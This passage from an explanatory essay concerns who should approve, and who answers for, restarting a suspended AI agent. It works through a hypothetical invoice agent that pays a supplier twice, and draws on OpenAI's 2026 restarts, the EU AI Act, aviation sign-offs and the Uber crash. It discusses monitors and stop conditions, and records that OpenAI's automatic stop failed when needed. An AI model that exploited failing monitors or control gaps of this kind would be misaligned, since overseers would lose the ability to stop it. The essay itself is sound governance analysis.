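On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published findings from a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The invoice company's finance manager is in a similar position if she has only the engineer's description of his own repair. She could ask a second engineer to run the replay.

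It also isn't clear who at OpenAI approved these restarts. In its post on the long-running model, OpenAI wrote only that "we concluded" limited access could return. In August it said it was introducing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and in September it said that people decide whether to pause or deploy systems. Neither statement names a person or a role. OpenAI may well have named approvers internally, but outsiders can't check whether they were independent of the teams that wanted the work to resume.

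### Deciding when to stop the agent again

The finance manager should set the conditions for another suspension before the agent resumes work, when nobody yet has to defend the decision to restart it. In September, OpenAI's staff had an alert but were unsure whether to stop the run. A condition should be specific enough for the person on duty to apply it without a discussion. For the invoice agent, the company might suspend all payments if:

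- the agent sends two payment requests for one invoice, even if the bank rejects the second;
- the bank can't confirm the result of a payment within ten minutes;
- somebody changes the model, the retry step or the connection to the bank;
- an alert goes unanswered for 15 minutes;
- the two-week trial ends and nobody has renewed the agent's permissions.

Suspending the agent after a single duplicate works well in the first week. If the agent fails on 1% of invoices, there is a 95% chance that at least one duplicate will appear among the first 300. If it fails on only 0.1%, the company will suspend it needlessly about a quarter of the time. At €5 per invoice, each day of needless suspension costs about €300.

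The company should also test the automatic stop, since OpenAI's failed when it was needed. Before the agent regains access to the bank, an engineer can send two harmless requests with the same invoice number to the stand-in bank and check that the monitor suspends the agent. If the agent keeps running, the finance manager should not reinstate it until the monitor works.

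## Who is responsible if an approved reinstatement goes wrong?

Suppose the finance manager reinstates the invoice agent at 15:40 with all its old permissions, and the treasurer adds the required second approval. The next morning another bank confirmation goes missing. The engineer's new retry step creates a new reference for every attempt, so the bank treats the retry as a separate payment, and the agent pays a carton supplier €21,600 twice. The supplier becomes insolvent the same week, and the company will probably recover very little.

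"Who is responsible?" can mean who has to explain the decision, whom the employer may discipline, who has to pay, whom a prosecutor could charge, or who behaved badly. The answers can differ, because a person may have to explain a decision without having done anything wrong.

| | Explain | Face discipline | Pay for the loss | Face criminal charges | Deserve moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
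| Finance manager | Why she restored full access | If she ignored a known gap in the checks | Rarely, and mostly to her employer | Only for dishonesty or something close to it | Depends on what she knew and could refuse |
| Reviewer | How he traced the cause | If his report was careless | Rarely | As above | For his report, but not for her decision |
| Owner | Why nobody tested the repair properly | If the owner skipped or misreported a test | Rarely | As above | For a poor repair or a misleading request |
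| Employer | How it organised the decision | Not applicable | Usually | In some countries, mainly after deaths or fraud | For poor staffing, rules or incentives |
| Software supplier | What its product did | Not applicable | If it broke its contract or the law | Rarely | If it hid a fault it knew about |

The treasurer is in much the same position as the finance manager.

### Explanations and discipline

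The finance manager made the decision, so she should be able to explain what she read, what she asked, and why she restored full access instead of setting a lower payment limit. The approval record will help her if it shows what was on her screen. The reviewer and the owner should also explain their own parts. People will share less information with the company if it treats every request for an explanation as an accusation.

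To discipline someone for a reinstatement that went wrong, the employer should be able to point to a rule or reasonable expectation that the person broke. If the company requires a replay before any reinstatement and the finance manager approved without one, a warning may be fair. If nobody told approvers what to check, dismissing her would mostly hide the company's own omission. The reviewer could only recommend, so the employer can judge him on the quality of his report but not on the decision to reinstate.

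Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, divides responsibility similarly in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." An executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision they can actually make. Another executive in the article suggests that a 99% approval rate probably indicates a rubber stamp. An employer shouldn't use that test in a disciplinary hearing, because a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

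### Who pays

The company bears the €21,600 loss first, because the money came from its account. It is also liable to anyone outside the company whom the failure harms. If the duplicate payment empties the account and another supplier is paid late, the company owes that supplier interest, even if it can prove that the finance manager was careless.

An employer is also generally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. English lawyers call this vicarious liability. The injured person can often sue the employee too, but the employer usually has more money and better insurance.

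An AI agent isn't an employee and has no legal personality, so a company can't pass the liability on to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also points out that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. After one duplicate payment, the invoice company could hardly claim that a second was unforeseeable, even though a different bug caused it.

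Whether the company could then recover the money from the finance manager depends on national law. In German labour courts, an employee owes the employer nothing for the slightest negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually the whole loss for gross negligence or intent, though the courts may reduce the amount if it is out of proportion to the employee's pay. Restoring an agent after reading an incomplete report would probably count as ordinary negligence at most, but a court might take a harsher view if the manager knew that nobody had tested the repair.

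The software supplier's liability depends mainly on its contract. The company's own engineer wrote the faulty retry step, so the supplier of the underlying AI model probably owes nothing. It would be different if the supplier's framework had repeated a completed payment after an interruption, as Khan's tests showed LangGraph would. Even then, many software contracts cap compensation, often at the fees paid over the previous year. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it. A patient injured because the ambulance agent failed might be able to use it, but the invoice company couldn't use it to recover its lost money.

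Suppliers may face more claims in future. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 US ruling that let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens candidates, had acted as the employers' agent. They also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over allegations, then unproven, that it had endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards.

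Blycha and colleagues argue more broadly that there is a "legal attribution gap", in that technical systems can establish that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a person or company, which gives them some interest in describing the gap as wide. The gap looks narrow for the invoice agent, which one company deployed to make payments from its own account. It would be wider if the agent had bargained with agents from three other companies and nobody could work out which agent had caused the loss.

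### When a mistake could be a crime

Most serious crimes require intention, recklessness or an extreme form of negligence. An honest misjudgement about a retry step would not normally involve any of these. The finance manager could commit a crime if she knew the carton supplier was about to fail and restarted the agent to send it money, or if she falsified the approval record afterwards. The same applies to the reviewer and the owner.

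The ambulance agent carries more legal risk because people may die. In England, a supervisor who restored it could face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, but the prosecution would have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death and that the supervisor's conduct was bad enough to be criminal. The organisation could also face a corporate manslaughter charge if the way its senior managers ran the service was a substantial part of a gross failure.

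### What the finance manager knew and could refuse

The case against the finance manager is strongest if she read in the report that nobody had replayed the failure, but approved the reinstatement anyway because nine invoices were due. She could have refused or asked staff to pay the nine by hand. Discipline and some moral blame would be reasonable.

Now suppose the owner told her the replay had passed when nobody had run it. She still has to explain her decision, but most of the blame moves to the owner. She might keep some of it if the claim was obviously doubtful, for instance because the engineer had finished the repair only four minutes earlier.

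In another version, she asks for a replay and the finance director tells her to approve by 16:00 or lose her bonus. She could click "Reject", but the director has largely made the decision for her and should answer for it. She may still deserve some blame for approving, because losing a bonus is a much weaker excuse than a threat of violence. If the agent could injure people, she would have a stronger duty to refuse.

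Finally, suppose the company took every sensible precaution. A second engineer ran several hundred replays, the agent resumed with a low payment limit, and the failure came from an unannounced change at the bank. The finance manager then made a good decision that had a bad result. The company pays for the loss, but there may be nobody who deserves blame.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its human oversight duties on organisations and few on the individual operator at the screen. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The Act also uses "operator" for companies such as these.

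The duties below apply only to high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Which systems | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(3)(d) | Provider | Remote biometric identification | Logs that identify the people who verified a result |
| Article 14(1)–(4) | Provider | All high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee, override and stop |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, through measures that also bind the deployer's use | Remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it |
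| Article 26(2) | Deployer | All high-risk systems | Oversight by people with competence, training, authority and support |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists most of the high-risk uses. An agent that pays invoices isn't among them, so none of the four provisions would cover the finance manager's decision. An agent that dispatches ambulances is on the list, as is software that screens job applicants. The list also includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If the invoice company used an AI system to score its reviewers on planted test cases, that scoring system could be high-risk even though the agent they review isn't.

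The two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising a person by comparing, say, their face with a database of many people. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system and it matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to each confirm the match before staff act on it. According to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. National or EU lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

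artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the matching requirement for logs, which must identify the people who took part in that verification. Other high-risk systems need logs too, but the Act doesn't say that those logs must name the reviewers. Annex III also excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so the finance manager's fingerprint or face sign-in doesn't trigger either rule.

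The ambulance agent's provider would have to build in a way to stop the agent and leave it "in a safe state". The ambulance service, as deployer, would have to choose overseers who meet the standard in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which includes competence, authority and support. A supervisor who understood the agent but needed a director's permission to overrule it would lack authority. Support is also necessary because a trained supervisor alone on a busy night may not be able to do the job.

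Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. But Article 26 doesn't require any particular person to approve resuming use, or set a test for doing so, so the deployer can organise that decision largely as it likes.

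Complying with these provisions doesn't guarantee that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether people catch problems. A checklist could show that the ambulance service had trained its supervisor, but not that he would notice an ambulance heading for the wrong side of the river. The experiments would cost far more, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of problems that overseers must catch.

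Fines under the EU AI Act fall on companies, not on the staff they assign to oversight. But an overseer's conduct can become evidence. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm and people question the company's compliance.

### The postponed dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices.

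A system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) links the postponement partly to the slow development of technical standards.

The rule on older systems could affect a reinstatement. If a hospital suspended an old patient-triage agent in 2028 and corrected one setting, it probably wouldn't have changed the design significantly. If it replaced the model and gave the agent new powers before restoring it, the Act might apply for the first time. The approver should therefore ask for legal advice both before and after a large repair.

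The Act's article on AI literacy already applies to the invoice company, because it covers all deployers, whatever the risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the Omnibus softened this to taking measures to support it. A short course for approvers might satisfy that duty without making the finance manager competent to judge a retry step.

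### Personal responsibility for bank managers

UK financial regulation goes further than the AI Act and attaches responsibility to named managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. The regulators can then act against a manager if:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened;
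- the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably take to prevent it.

The regulator has to prove all three. A manager isn't automatically liable because something failed in their area.

The case of Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, resembles a reinstatement that goes wrong. TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its IT supplier properly. Among other things, the bank had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them adequately. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

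This supports the view that an approver can't rely on a supplier's word alone that a system is ready. But Abarca was an executive with a large department and the power to demand evidence. The finance manager has neither, and the regime wouldn't cover a manufacturer anyway. If the invoice company copied the regime, the finance director would be a better choice for the named position, since the director can pay for a second engineer and decide how quickly the agent has to return.

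### Singapore's guidance and the laboratories' rules

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which has a section on making people "meaningfully accountable". According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, under the framework a company should tie each agent to a supervising person or department and divide responsibilities clearly, both internally and with outside suppliers. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added practices and case studies on subjects including automation bias and third-party agents.

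The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), makes clear that the framework is guidance. It sets no penalties, though a company that ignores it may still be liable under other law. Allowing a department to supervise an agent is practical, because supervision can continue when individual employees are away. It works less well for reinstatement decisions, since everyone in the finance department could assume that a colleague had made the decision. A company can avoid this by giving the department routine supervision and naming one approver for each restart.

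OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on who approves the release of a new model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

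These rules identify a position and, in effect, a person, which is more than many companies do. But they have two weaknesses when applied to reinstatement. First, they cover releasing models, whereas OpenAI's 2026 restarts concerned training and internal use, and OpenAI did not name an approver in its public accounts of those restarts. Second, a chief executive has strong commercial reasons to approve, and requiring a second officer's agreement helps only if that officer can refuse without losing their job.

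### What a mechanic's signature approves

US aviation law defines more precisely what someone approves by signing. eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* reproduces the rule, 14 CFR 43.9. After working on an aircraft, a mechanic must record the work and its completion date. If the work is satisfactory, the person who approves it adds their signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. The signature approves the aircraft's return to service "only for the work performed".

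AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #30* describes a Cessna owner who asked a workshop to find leaks in the cabin's pressurisation and replace a door seal, but didn't order an inspection of the whole aircraft. The mechanic's signature therefore covered only the repair, not a problem the mechanic had no reason to look for, such as a worn brake.

People other than the signer can also be responsible, even when the signature is narrow. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2014), the US aviation regulator, concluded that any mechanic who does maintenance improperly may face enforcement, not just the mechanic who approves the work, because the rules on methods and quality apply to "each person" who performs maintenance. By the same reasoning, the engineer who wrote the retry step is still responsible for it after the finance manager presses "Reinstate".

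A signer also can't always rely on a customer who lacks the knowledge to check the work. AviationPros' *Return to Service and Airworthiness* describes a mechanic who faced losing his certificate over logbook entries. The adjudicators dismissed a defence based on the aircraft's owner, because the owner wasn't technically competent to judge whether the entries were accurate. The hearing officer replaced revocation with a suspension and a new examination, and both sides appealed.

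The invoice company could divide its approvals in the same way:

- The engineer signs that the new retry step keeps one reference per invoice, and lists the tests.
- The reviewer signs that this explains the duplicate payment.
- The finance manager signs that the agent may make payments of up to €5,000 for one week.

With these statements, an investigator could see at once that the engineer's was false.

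The comparison has limits. Under the repair-station rules in the eCFR, an inspector must examine the work before the station approves an article for return to service, and the employee who signs the approval must hold the appropriate certificate. There is no comparable licence for people who repair AI agents. Mechanics also follow a manufacturer's manual or another accepted method, and must leave the aircraft at least as good as its original or properly altered condition. That standard would not be enough for the invoice agent, because its original condition included the fault.

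Somebody must also judge the whole system, since the agent may remain unsafe even if every part of a repair is correct. In aviation, the pilot in command has to decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The finance manager has a similar task when she restores the agent's access to the bank. It would be unfair to others if she limited her statement to her own decision to avoid asking whether anyone had checked the whole agent.

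### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, while the technology and the organisation behind it escape much of the criticism. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

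One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but the operators had been misled by a control room light that suggested a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases people made mistakes that the design of the system had made more likely.

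The finance manager could easily end up in the same position. She can't read the code, and her information comes from the people who want the agent back. If the company's report on the second duplicate begins with "the finance manager approved the restart", readers may never reach the paragraph about the engineer who ran no replay. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement for human involvement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

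### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take control if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to prevent needless stops. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

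The board nevertheless gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Police believed she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another device.

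Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

Elish's concept fits this case only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she could have seen the danger by looking up, so she had more than "little" control. It seems fair to blame her for not watching the road. But Uber decided on the software, the braking and the crew, and gave one person a monotonous task in which lapses of attention were predictable. Only Vasquez was criminally convicted, and that distribution of blame does look like a crumple zone.

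Unlike Vasquez, the finance manager couldn't have seen the problem by looking carefully at her screen, because it didn't show that the retry step created a new reference each time. If she asked the right questions and got a false answer, she fits Elish's description better than Vasquez does, but if she didn't open the report, her conduct is more like Vasquez looking at a phone.

### Does a named approver make people more careful?

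The best reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for a decision. One executive in ITPro's article would not allow an AI workflow to run without a named owner.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer errors from relying on automation when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The task was a laboratory simulation, so the result doesn't establish that the threat of dismissal improves decisions at work.

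The kind of accountability seems to matter a great deal. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed earlier research and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves. The audience should also be well informed, have no known preference, and care more about how they reached the decision than about the outcome. The invoice company reveals its preference when it includes a reminder about nine urgent invoices in its request for reinstatement.

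Blame can also produce too much caution. On the invented figures used earlier, restarting the agent a day sooner makes sense for the company if the chance of a repeat is below 5%. Suppose that being disciplined for a repeat would be as bad for the finance manager as losing €4,000, and that a day's delay would be as bad as losing €20. She would then restart the agent only if the chance of a repeat was below 0.5% (20 ÷ 4,000), a limit ten times stricter than the company's. If the finance director's anger made the delay as bad as losing €400, the manager's limit would rise to 10%, and she would take risks that the company shouldn't want.

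The company therefore has to consider both the pressure on her to restart the agent and the pressure to keep it paused. It can judge her by whether her choice was reasonable given the information she had, and it can examine needless delays as well as bad restarts. Adding her name to the record without changing anything else could push her toward either mistake.

In *Response to Consultation*, a submission on the use of AI by financial institutions, Erik P proposes that high-impact actions go ahead only with a credential that identifies the responsible parties. He points out that ordinary logs record what happened but not who authorised it. His credential lists the developer, the deployer and the operator, which is better than listing only the last person to approve the action. It would help an investigator find the people to question, but it can't establish how much each of them knew.

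### When is it fair to blame the approver?

Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people, at least partly, for what they did in ignorance or under compulsion. That idea leads to five conditions for holding an approver responsible. The table shows where the company should look if the finance manager fails to meet one of them through no fault of her own.

| Condition | Question about the finance manager | If the answer is no, examine |
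|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did she know about the gap in the tests, or could she reasonably have found out? | Whoever wrote the report or withheld the result |
| Time | Could she study the case before deciding? | Whoever set the deadline or the workload |
| Competence | Could she judge the question she was asked? | Whoever chose and trained the approvers |
| Power to refuse | Could she keep the agent suspended? | Whoever designed the process |
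| Freedom from pressure | Could she refuse without serious harm to herself? | Whoever applied the pressure |

Knowledge has to include what she could reasonably have found out, because otherwise she could protect herself by never opening the report. How much she should check depends on the danger. It is reasonable to expect her to ask whether anyone has replayed the failure before the agent regains access to the bank, but not to find a bug that a trained engineer overlooked.

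She also had more time than the reminder suggested, because staff could have paid the nine invoices by hand. If she knew this, the deadline is a poor excuse. A dispatch supervisor with four minutes to decide about the ambulance agent has a much better excuse.

Lack of competence is the hardest condition to judge, since people are often unaware of what they don't understand. The finance manager needs to recognise that the reviewer's report contains a technical claim she can't check, and to ask someone who can, but she doesn't need to be able to program. If she assured the company that she understood the repair when she didn't, she is responsible for that assurance. If the company appointed her because no one else was available and ignored her objections, it has little right to complain about her judgement.

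The reviewer must be able to stop a reinstatement by refusing it. Some processes pass a refused request to one manager after another until somebody agrees, so a refusal only delays the restart. She should also be able to approve a limited reinstatement, such as one with read-only access. If the dashboard offers only full access or refusal, its designers share responsibility for her choice of full access.

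Every job involves some pressure, so ordinary impatience from colleagues can't excuse everything. A threat to the approver's job is more serious, and so is a bonus that depends on how many invoices the agent processes. Vasquez would meet most of the five conditions better than her defenders might expect, because she knew her task, could see the road and was able to brake. The monotony of the work weakens the case against her but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't weaken the case against Uber.

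These conditions are a matter of degree, and failing one doesn't always excuse a person completely. They are also easier to judge before a failure than afterwards, when everyone knows which detail mattered. The finance manager could record at 15:40 that she is relying on the owner's statement about the replay, that she can't check the code, and that the finance director asked for a decision by 16:00. If she can't honestly sign without all three qualifications, she should probably leave the agent suspended until the morning.
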